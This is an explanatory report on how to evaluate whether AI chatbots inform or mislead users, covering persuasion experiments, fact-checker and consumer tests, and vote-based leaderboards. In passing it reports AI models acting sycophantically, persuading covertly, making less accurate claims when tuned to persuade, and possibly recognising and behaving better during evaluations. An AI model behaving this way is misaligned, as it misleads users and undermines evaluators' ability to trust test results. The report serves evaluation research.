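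In the main experiment, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false, on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. If all the statements had been true, someone who became more inclined to believe everything would have appeared to learn a lot. Participants then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again. Some used a search engine, and the others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral. The two topics each person didn't research served as a further comparison.

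After researching a topic, people agreed more with true statements about it and less with false ones. Research with either AI or search improved knowledge by 0.26 in the units of the researchers' statistical model. The gain was 0.02 larger with AI than with search, well within the margin of error. AI users finished slightly sooner, in about 18 minutes on average compared with 20 for search users.

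The study's title is a little stronger than this result supports. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. Their margin of error for the difference between AI and search ran from −0.09 to 0.13. They argue that this supports equivalence because it covers the whole negligible range, but the usual standard requires the margin of error to fit inside that range. The experiment shows that both methods helped and that a large disadvantage for AI is unlikely. But the AI could still have been worse than search by about a third of the average gain, or better by half of it.

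In further experiments with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a side chosen at random. Neither instruction made a measurable difference to what people learned on average. People's beliefs may still have changed a good deal, because a model that argues for a random side will push some people towards the truth and others away from it, and the two effects can cancel out in the average.

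The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for general readers, concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated, but warns that the results could change with new models. The study covered one country, one election and four issues, in short sessions with a few models, none of them known for a strong political bias. The models generally couldn't search the web, though most assistants now can, and search engines have since added AI summaries, so the same comparison would mean something different today. Participants also rated the statements soon after their research, so the results don't show how long they remembered what they learned.

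A trial like this also misses changes in beliefs that its questions don't cover. If an assistant steered traders towards its maker's paid filing software, the traders might still get all ten statements about tax right.

### Persuading people and informing them

An assistant can change people's beliefs a great deal without making them more accurate. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade raised its effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and instructing it how to argue raised the effect by up to 27%. These methods worked largely by making the models put more information into their arguments.

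The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded people, since a model that makes more claims may also get more of them wrong. But an evaluator who measured only how far people changed their minds would rate the less accurate versions highest.

The effect of one conversation may also be a poor predictor of the effect of months of ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's position on an economic policy in conversations that touched on it. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for a single conversation with open persuasion.

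Perhaps the topic seldom came up, or people paid little attention to an argument they hadn't asked for. In either case, a trial that has people discuss one subject probably overstates how much an assistant changes their views on it in daily life. The result is less reassuring about false answers to questions people do ask. The potter, for example, brings up the tax rules herself and intends to act on the answer. The experiment also measured opinions on a policy question with no agreed right answer, so it doesn't show whether anyone became better or worse informed.

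A measurement can account for truth by comparing how well an assistant argues for true claims and for false ones. Finnveden calls this asymmetric persuasion in the 2024 essay for Forethought. Suppose an assistant convinces 30 in 100 people of a true claim but only 10 in 100 of a false one. Its users have some protection, because its arguments work better when they are right. If it convinced 30 in both cases, its success would not be evidence that its claims were true. Finnveden mentions an early test in which models seemed clearly better at persuading people of true claims, but that was in 2024, and models have since become far more capable.

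### Tests that need little or no answer key

All these methods require somebody to know which claims are true. Finnveden lists things that an independent evaluator could measure. Some also require this knowledge, such as the share of an assistant's statements that are clearly true, debatable or clearly false. Two others are tests that need little agreement about the truth, so they are useful for politics and other disputed subjects.

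The first method checks whether the assistant contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. The evaluator asks the same question while posing as different people, such as supporters of rival parties. If the assistant tells one that a tax cut raised employment and the other that it didn't, at least one answer is false, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which. Counting these contradictions gives a minimum error rate. If the assistant contradicts itself on 12 of 100 questions, each put to two audiences, at least 12 of its 200 answers (6%) are wrong.

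A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so the evaluator should also ask the assistant each question twice for the same audience. If the assistant contradicts itself on 5% of questions even then, only the other seven percentage points suggest that it is adjusting its claims to the listener. The evaluator also has to distinguish contradictions from harmless differences. A doctor and a patient may need different amounts of detail about a drug, and the right answer about a tax allowance depends on where the trader lives.

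An assistant that tells everybody the same falsehood will pass this test. Finnveden's other test can catch some of those cases. It looks for uneven treatment of questions that are alike except that an honest answer to one might be awkward for the assistant's maker or for a political side. For example, the evaluator could ask about the drawbacks of the maker's filing software, then about those of a rival product. The assistant might be more evasive about one of them, use a different tone, or rely on very different sources. Such differences would reveal a slant even if both answers were accurate.

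This test works only if the two questions deserve the same treatment. If the rival's software has more drawbacks, an honest assistant should list more. One solution is to write two fictional product descriptions and swap the companies' names, so that any difference must come from the names. That is harder in politics, because two parties' policies are never identical and the evidence may favour one of them. An uneven result there is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the assistant is misleading people. A company could also pass the test by making its assistant equally vague about everything, which would leave its users knowing less.

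### Where the right answer comes late or never

Evaluators can score forecasts against what later happens, without relying on anyone's opinion, if they define in advance exactly what counts as a yes. AI systems now forecast about as well as professional forecasters. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest also open to people.

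*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) describes how the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. Wilson reports that their lead was similarly small in the spring, but 20 points a year before that.

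A record like this can justify trust in a system's forecasts even if nobody can follow its reasoning, but it takes many questions to build. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good. Even after 100 forecasts at 70%, the share that come true will often differ from 70% by five percentage points through luck alone. The record also applies only to the system that made the forecasts. The systems in these contests may work differently from an ordinary chatbot, so someone who asks a chatbot about next year's interest rates can't assume that it forecasts as well.

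Forecasts about the distant future are harder still to evaluate, because the answers come too late for the scores to be useful. Finnveden suggests training capable models only on old data. For instance, a model trained only on text from 2005 or earlier could forecast the following 20 years, and evaluators could score its forecasts immediately. They would have to make sure that its training data included no later text. Even then, skill at forecasting 2025 from 2005 might not carry over to forecasting 2060, especially if AI greatly changes the world in between.

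Evaluators can sometimes test an explanation of a concept by asking readers to use the concept, since no event settles whether the explanation was good. Someone who has read an explanation of calibration should be able to look at two weather forecasters' records and pick the better calibrated one. Evaluators can give half the readers one explanation and half another, then compare how clear each group found its explanation with how well the group did on the task. If readers find an explanation clear but do poorly on the task, it has satisfied them without teaching them much. This test works only when people agree on how to apply the concept. Philosophers who disagree about what fairness is will also disagree about which cases are fair, so they couldn't agree on an answer key.

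Researchers could instead find out which kinds of argument and procedure help people reach the truth on questions with known answers, then use those methods on questions without them. Finnveden considers such experiments among the most promising projects, but accepts that what works in technical subjects may not work in vaguer and more political ones. Finnveden also suggests that groups with different politics each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the results converge. If the AIs agreed, that would be some evidence that their answer is right, since the groups would have no common wish to reach it. The evidence would be weaker if the AIs had all been trained on much the same text, because they could then share the same mistakes.

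Moral questions usually have a factual part that evaluators can score. If a man asks an assistant whether he should move his mother into a care home, evaluators can check what it tells him about the cost and about how residents of such homes tend to fare. Finnveden expects AI to help people with moral questions partly by showing them the realistic consequences of a principle and the factual disagreements that underlie moral ones.

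That still leaves the question of what he owes his mother. An evaluator could check whether the assistant would give her the same advice it gives him, and whether he keeps his view after hearing the best objections to it. Those checks might expose flattery or manipulation, but he could keep his view after hearing the objections and still be wrong. His own opinion of the conversation wouldn't be enough either, since many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the sycophantic model as objective and fair.

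## What do independent tests of chatbots show, and how far do they guide a choice?

The potter can't make such measurements herself, but fact-checkers, broadcasters and consumer groups now test well-known chatbots and publish the results. Most ask the chatbots practical questions and have people who know the subject mark the answers.

### What the testers asked and found

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Some were simple factual questions, and others were about contested subjects such as asylum support and voter ID. According to *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which the charity published in October, staff marked the answers by hand on five criteria: factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency, and "civic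 responsibility", which includes balance on political questions.

Many answers were reliable, and the chatbots didn't repeat the main falsehoods circulating about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes gave old information as current, or gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* gives examples. On September 15, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini calculated its own figure for small-boat arrivals in the first half of the year by subtracting July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526. That total included August 1, so Gemini's answer of 12,210 included an extra day.

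The consumer organisation Which? has run two tests. In September 2025 it asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Its experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Perplexity scored highest, ChatGPT second lowest and Meta AI lowest.

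The testers put deliberate mistakes in a few of the questions. In one, they asked how to invest a £25,000 annual Isa allowance, when people could put only £20,000 a year into these tax-free accounts. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure.

In 2026, Which? put 15 questions about personal finance to the free versions of five tools. Each answer could earn up to 20 marks on each of five criteria.

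| Criterion | Gemini | Copilot | Google AI Overviews | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 66% | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Honesty | 69% | 69% | 69% | 65% | 69% |
| Relevance and usefulness | 67% | 66% | 64% | 58% | 56% |
| Clarity and context | 70% | 71% | 63% | 66% | 68% |
| Ethical responsibility | 69% | 60% | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Overall | 68% | 66% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

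These are average marks, so Gemini's 67% for accuracy doesn't mean that 67% of its answers were right. ChatGPT, for example, invented a savings product and sent the user to a pensions service that had closed. Copilot gave capital gains tax rates that hadn't applied since October 2024, as did AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries collected more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Every broadcaster asked the same 30 main questions, taken from real searches, and some added their own. Journalists marked the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

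The EBU found at least one significant fault in 45% of the 2,709 answers to the main questions. It found significant problems with sources in 31% of answers and with accuracy in 20%, while 14% lacked important context. One Copilot answer named Francis as the current pope but also gave the date of his death.

The broadcasters have a stake in these results because they complain that AI assistants misrepresent their reporting and may draw readers away from it. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favouring one assistant, but the journalists could still have been strict with all four.

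NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat falsehoods. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts take ten false claims that are spreading online and put each to a chatbot in three ways, for a total of 30 prompts per chatbot. They pose as an innocent user who wants the facts, as someone who assumes the claim is true, and as someone who wants help spreading it. In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

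The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, built CitizenQuery-UK, a set of about 22,000 artificially generated questions about public services. The test compares AI models' answers with information from the government's website, gov.uk. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that models rarely answered "I don't know" when they lacked the information. Smaller, cheaper models often did about as well as large ones, so the institute warns governments against long contracts with whichever company is temporarily ahead.

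### Why the rankings disagree

These results conflict on whether Gemini or Perplexity is the better choice. The NewsGuard figures in the table come from August 2025, when the company first named individual chatbots (Desmarais, 2025, *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*). The second row is calculated from the EBU's published counts.

| Test | Measure | Gemini | Perplexity | Better result |
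|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, May–June 2025 | Answers with any significant fault | 76% | 30% | Perplexity |
| EBU, May–June 2025 | Answers with significant factual errors, leaving out misquotation | 14% | 16% | Gemini, slightly |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims repeated | about 17% | about 47% | Gemini |
| Which?, September 2025 | Overall mark, 40 questions | – | highest of six | Perplexity |
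| Which?, 2026 | Overall mark, 15 questions | 68% | 60% | Gemini |

Gemini came last in the EBU's overall results because of its sourcing. In 72% of its answers, the journalists found a significant sourcing problem, such as a missing link or a claim that the linked page didn't support. The other three assistants had such problems in 15 to 24% of answers. Gemini had the lowest rate of factual errors of the four, while Copilot's rate was 18% and ChatGPT's was 20%. When the EBU also counted inaccurate quotations, all four had rates between 18 and 22%. The study was therefore a good reason to avoid Gemini if you wanted to check its answers, but hardly any reason to think it got more facts wrong.

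NewsGuard tested the chatbots about two months after the EBU, so updates are probably not the main reason the rankings differ. The two organisations measured different abilities. A chatbot may link to its sources reliably and still repeat a false claim from an unreliable site.

Perplexity's fall from first to joint last in the Which? tests is harder to explain, since the same organisation ran both. One possible reason is that the 2025 test covered four subjects and the 2026 test covered only money. Rankings varied by subject in 2025, when Gemini did better than AI Overviews on money and consumer rights but worse on law and health, even though Google makes both. Perplexity may already have been mediocre on money in 2025 and come first because it did well on the other subjects.

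Which? also changed its marking, adding honesty as a criterion and merging relevance with usefulness. Perplexity's lowest mark in 2026 was 47%, for ethical responsibility. Under this heading in the 2025 test, Which? had criticised overconfident advice and tools that seldom told people to consult a professional. Without this criterion, Perplexity's average rises to about 63%, ahead of ChatGPT's, and Gemini's lead shrinks from nearly nine points to five and a half. A user who already knows to consult a professional might reasonably ignore this criterion.

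Graders can reach very different results even when they follow the same instructions. In the EBU study, the share of answers with a significant fault ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each marked about 120 answers to the main questions, so chance would usually move a result by no more than about nine points either way, much less than this gap. Assistants may do worse in some languages, and the EBU accepts that some journalists probably applied the scale more strictly than others.

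The tools also changed between the two Which? tests, and a tool's accuracy can change a lot in six months. In the BBC's tests, the share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% in December 2024 to 25% in mid-2025, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve. This comparison is rough because the BBC used new questions in the second round and had tested paid versions of some assistants in the first.

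The published marks are not enough to work out how much each of these causes contributed to Perplexity's fall. Which? could have investigated this by giving the new versions the old money questions and having the same experts mark the old and new answers together, without telling them which year each answer came from. Any remaining difference would come from changes in the tools or from luck.

### The margin of error on a short test

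If five assistants were equally good, the winner of one test would have a one-in-five chance of coming last in the next by luck alone.

When each answer is simply right or wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. An assistant that gets 60% right on a 15-question test has a margin of 25 percentage points either way, so its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 85%. With 40 questions, the margin is 15 points.

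A mark out of 100 gives more information than a tick or a cross. If an assistant's marks for individual questions typically differ from its average by 20 points, the margin of error on that average is about 10 points with 15 questions (1.96 × 20 ÷ √15) and about 6 points with 40.

Comparing two assistants on the same questions requires knowing how much the gap between their scores varies from question to question. If the gap also typically varies by 20 points, its margin of error on a 15-question test is again about 10 points. Gemini's lead of nearly nine points over Perplexity in 2026 could then be luck, and its two-point lead over Copilot would be almost no evidence of a real difference.

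Google objected that the 15 questions Which? asked were not a representative sample. This is a good argument against relying on the ranking, even though Google's own product came first. But a small sample doesn't excuse individual mistakes, such as giving a tax rate that expired in 2024.

Even 50 questions may not be enough to show which chatbot is most reliable. In February 2025, researchers put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots (BMJ, 2026). Kurir's *Testirali su 5 popularnih četbotova, jedan se posebno obrukao!* reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 40% of Gemini's, but the researchers found that the overall differences between the five weren't statistically significant.

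Repeating the same questions adds less information about a chatbot's general accuracy than asking new ones. Asked daily for ten weeks, Full Fact's 22 questions could produce 22 × 70 = 1,540 answers from each chatbot. But a chatbot that gets a question right on Monday is more likely to get it right on Tuesday. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of times each question is asked and ρ is the correlation between repeated results. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 35.5, so the 1,540 answers measure general accuracy about as precisely as answers to 43 separate questions would. Daily repetition is much better for measuring how often a chatbot changes its answer, which a test that asks each question once would miss.

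CitizenQuery-UK has so many questions that sampling error is negligible. But even a large test can mislead if its artificial questions differ from what people ask, or if companies have replaced the models by the time someone reads the results.

### Why a user may get a different answer

Testers don't always use the same product as the public. In an earlier trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact used an API, a connection for programmers, to ask several models about claims that its reporters were about to check. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, including answers from several models that described an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real. OpenAI replied that using an API wasn't the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models, and that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them.

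Google's retest is inconclusive because it came later. Full Fact had routinely published its own articles on these claims soon after the first questions, and some models had corrected their answers by citing those articles. The website may have done better because it ran a better model or because the right answer was online by then.

The EBU and Which? tested chatbots through their ordinary apps and websites. The EBU chose the free versions because most people probably use them, so its results may understate how well paid versions perform. Settings can also matter. OpenAI told Which? in 2026 that ChatGPT gave different results in OpenAI's own tests with web search switched on.

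Companies can also replace a model between the test and the publication of its results. The EBU collected its answers in May and June 2025 and published them in October. By then, OpenAI had moved free ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5. A product can also change a good deal under the same name, as ChatGPT did when an update in April 2025 made it more flattering.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, even without an update. Full Fact asked when England last won a major football trophy. On some days several models correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on others they answered 2022. A user who asks only once won't know that the answer varies.

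Answers also depend on who is asking and how. When Which? asked about travel insurance in 2026 without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini said insurers look back through a customer's medical history for a period that doesn't match British practice. In a study of climate questions by University College London and UNESCO, the same model gave different answers to nearly half the questions depending on the language. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026) reports that average accuracy was lower in the 12 other languages than in English, by 10 to 16% for some models and a few percentage points for others.

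The same researchers had users argue with 15 of the models about common misconceptions. After several rounds, accuracy had fallen by 30 to 35%. The first objection was usually enough to change the answer, even if the user said only "I don't think that's right".

Personalisation widens the gap between a test and ordinary use. In 2025, Which? used a clean browser for every question so that earlier searches couldn't influence the answers. The potter's own assistant may remember where she lives and give her the right country's rules. It may also remember that she hopes to claim both the allowance and her costs, and a sycophantic assistant might then tell her that she can.

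A model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models could tell test material from real use in 1,000 examples. Given a random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have become much more capable since, so newer ones may well be better at this.

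A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. The risk that it will is probably small when a tester asks something ordinary, such as whether voters need ID, because thousands of real users ask the same thing. The risk is greater when the questions look like an exam, or when the tester asks for an article promoting a well-known hoax.

### Questions chosen to trip chatbots

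All the questions in NewsGuard's tests concern false claims already in circulation, and in two of the three forms the user either believes the claim or wants to spread it. The results therefore don't measure the share of chatbots' everyday answers that are false. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* describes a NewsGuard audit of Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, that used false claims about the Iran war. Le Chat did much better with neutral questions than with leading or malicious ones.

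Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 5% of replies to innocent questions, 20% of replies to leading questions that assume the claim is true, and 60% of replies to malicious questions from people who want to spread it. NewsGuard gives each group equal weight, so the chatbot's overall rate is about 28%. If 90% of real questions about such claims are innocent, 9% leading and 1% malicious, the rate in ordinary use is about 7%. The rate across all questions would be lower still, since most have nothing to do with a current hoax.

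NewsGuard defends the three forms by saying they reflect ways people use chatbots, and this is a fair reason to include them. People who have seen a rumour often ask about it as though it were true, and propagandists use AI to write articles. A company that wants to fix these weaknesses also learns more from hard questions than from easy ones. But none of this shows that the three forms are equally common, so the average across them is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user will be misled.

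NewsGuard's results also vary a good deal from month to month. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025. But NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of only 20% for July 2025. Comparing July 2024 with July 2025 might have produced a much less alarming headline. The July and August tests covered slightly different sets of chatbots, and with only ten false claims per test, one month's selection may be harder than another's.

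Some of the rise over the year came from chatbots answering more prompts. According to NewsGuard, they often declined to answer in 2024 but answered every prompt in August 2025. This meant they could debunk more false claims and also repeat more.

Chatbots can do much better on different questions. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard's own researchers on 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, although some of the AI summaries in search engines were more concerning.

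Before August 2025, NewsGuard didn't name the chatbots in its results. It argued in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that every major chatbot was vulnerable, and that naming the worst would draw attention away from an industry-wide problem. The company later decided that the public and policymakers needed to see how each tool performed. Naming chatbots puts pressure on particular companies, but each chatbot is tested with only 30 prompts, so readers can easily take a small difference too seriously.

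Trick questions can't explain all the bad results, though. The EBU chose its questions without regard to difficulty and still found significant accuracy problems in a fifth of answers. That figure, too, depends on what counts as an error. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about BBC stories published the same day. The best got more than 90% right when choosing from a list of answers, and did 11 to 13% worse when answering in their own words. These models were newer than the EBU's, and each question had one specific answer, whereas an EBU journalist could mark down a long reply for one misleading detail.

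### Which questions need the most care

The tests agree much more on which kinds of questions chatbots answer badly than on which chatbot is best. Full Fact, Which? and the EBU all found chatbots presenting outdated facts as current, although they used different questions and graders and ran their tests more than a year apart. Full Fact and Which? both found chatbots ignoring differences between parts of the UK.

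In the EBU's results, leaving out problems with sources, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant fault, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The four assistants' accuracy results differed far less, by no more than four percentage points. At least for news in mid-2025, a user could therefore avoid more errors by being careful about what she asked than by switching assistants.

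A later test by Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, found a similar pattern. The company put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports errors in 26% of answers on lasting subjects and 44% of answers on breaking news. An AI model marked the answers, so the exact rates deserve some caution. Forum AI also found that 90% of answers about elections failed, but that figure combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources. Nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

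Chatbots sometimes handle recent news well, as the high scores in the study by Suzgun and colleagues show. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an account of the same study, reports that the chatbots did worse in Hindi and relied heavily on English-language sources even for news in other languages. They also had more trouble when the question contained a mistake, like the one about the £25,000 Isa allowance.

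A ranking can still help when the gap is large and concerns something the user needs. In mid-2025, someone who wanted links to check had good reason to prefer Perplexity to Gemini, provided neither company had changed its product since the tests. The rankings are less useful to the potter, because none of these tests measured how well each assistant knows the tax rules for small traders. Those rules change and vary by place, so she has good reason to check the current official guidance whichever assistant she asks.

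## Do rankings based on users' votes show which assistant is more accurate?

Expert tests tend to be small because experts' time is expensive. Vote-based leaderboards collect far more judgements by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers, and they rank the models by those choices. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023. The French government runs another, Compar:IA.

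### From a vote to a rank

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site of the same name, where a visitor types any question and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. She can continue the conversation with both before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". She learns which models she was comparing only after she votes.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every AI model a single score. If two AI models have scores *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A's answer is

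1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A model with a 400-point lead has a 91% chance, while a 100-point lead gives it a 64% chance and a 20-point lead only 53%.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score wouldn't change the predictions. A score therefore shows how a model compares with other models, not how often it is right. If every assistant wrongly told the potter to claim both the allowance and her costs, one of them would still rank first.

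A single score per model also lets Arena compare models that voters have never compared directly. If voters prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, the predicted odds of A beating C are six to one. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found from 1.8 million Arena votes that these predictions are less accurate for closely related models. Excluding ties, Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its battles with the smaller Llama 3 8B, although their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Voters may favour one of two similar answers more consistently because they focus on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but it matters to someone deciding whether a new version is worth paying for.

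### The case for asking users

A fixed test contains only the questions its makers thought of, and once those are public, they may end up in a model's training data. Arena's questions are new and come from people who wanted an answer. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes there, in more than 100 languages. They vote before they see the models' names, so a famous brand gets no advantage.

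Many of these questions have no answer key. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations with models that could search the web, and only 19% of the questions were requests for a simple fact. People more often wanted a recommendation, an analysis or help with a problem. The person who asked also knows what she wanted, which an outside marker would have to guess.

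Users' votes usually match experts' judgments. Chiang and colleagues found that voters agreed 72 to 83% of the time with experts who checked the facts. In a smaller check by Miroyan and colleagues, experts agreed with the user on 68% of comparisons, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But Miroyan and colleagues say they do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one.

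### How a less accurate assistant can win

Suppose assistant A is right 95% of the time and assistant B 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are either both right or both wrong on 86% of questions, so accuracy can't decide those votes. Suppose voters pick the right answer 70% of the time on the other 14%. A then gets 8% of all votes from those questions and B gets 6%, so A's better accuracy gives it a lead of only two percentage points.

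B can easily offset that on the remaining questions. If voters like its style slightly better and choose it on 53% of them, B wins 51.6% of all votes and ranks about 11 points above A. Collecting more votes won't correct this and will make B's lead more certain.

Some evidence suggests that voters reward qualities other than accuracy. In one experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 people made 400 choices between a false answer and a true but uninformative one, and chose the false one 68% of the time. In the votes that Miroyan and colleagues collected, answers with more citations won more often. The association was almost as strong for citations irrelevant to the claim as for citations that supported it, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in their statistical model. An AI system checked the citations, in about 800 conversations, and the result is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier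 finding that many people never open the links.

Voters may also favor answers that agree with them, since people preferred sycophantic answers in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), which proposes rankings that users can adapt to their own needs, concludes that rankings based on preference put only weak pressure on models to be factually correct.

### Bold text and varied vocabulary

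The most detailed study of style comes from Compar:IA, which works much like Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes in French that picked a winner. They measured each answer's formatting, length, readability and vocabulary. They then added the differences in these features between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how strongly each feature was associated with winning, after allowing for which models wrote the answers.

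Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable associations with winning. When one answer used one standard deviation more bold text than the other, a typical difference between two answers, its odds of winning were 11% higher. An answer that would otherwise win half the time would then win about 52.6% of the time. For vocabulary, which the researchers measured by counting different words within short stretches of text, the odds were 16.8% higher.

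These estimates depend heavily on what else the analysis includes. Considered alone, bold text went with 27% higher odds. The figure fell to 19% once the researchers allowed for headings, lists and other formatting, and to 11% once they added length and language. Long answers tend to contain more bold text and lists, so the votes can't show precisely how much each contributes.

Bold text was also more strongly associated with winning in politics, law and health than in education or business. This could be because people rely more on appearance when they can't judge the content. But some of the groups were small, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading much into the order of these fields.

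A small advantage in each vote can change a model's rank a lot, because many models have similar scores. When the researchers adjusted for all the features they had measured, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. Compar:IA's public leaderboard lets users turn an adjustment for length and formatting on or off. On July 27, 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

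Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate by comparing the rankings with tests that don't use votes. The table shows three of the seven comparisons. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings had the same order, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Outside test | Models in both | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
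| Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Aider Polyglot, programming tasks | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation slightly in all seven comparisons, though each difference could be due to chance. The full adjustment lowered it in six. So there is no evidence that adjusting for style makes the rankings a better guide to which models are more capable. But the broad index didn't cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so we can't use it to tell whether the most striking changes on the public leaderboard were improvements.

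Bold text may win votes whatever the answer says, in which case the adjustment removes a bias. Another plausible explanation is that better models organise their answers more clearly, so the adjustment removes part of what makes them better. For example, the potter may be less likely to confuse her two options if an assistant sets them out under separate headings.

An experiment that showed people the same content with different formatting could distinguish between the explanations. Until someone runs one, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. If a model ranks high in only one, readers will at least know that its rank depends on how its answers look.

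### Private tests before release

A company that wants a high rank can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million Arena battles and found that some companies had done this, including Meta, which tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

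Testing many versions raises a company's highest score partly through luck. If a company submits 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues showed the effect of chance by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

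Arena replied that these scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise, and the more important question is how much it benefits.

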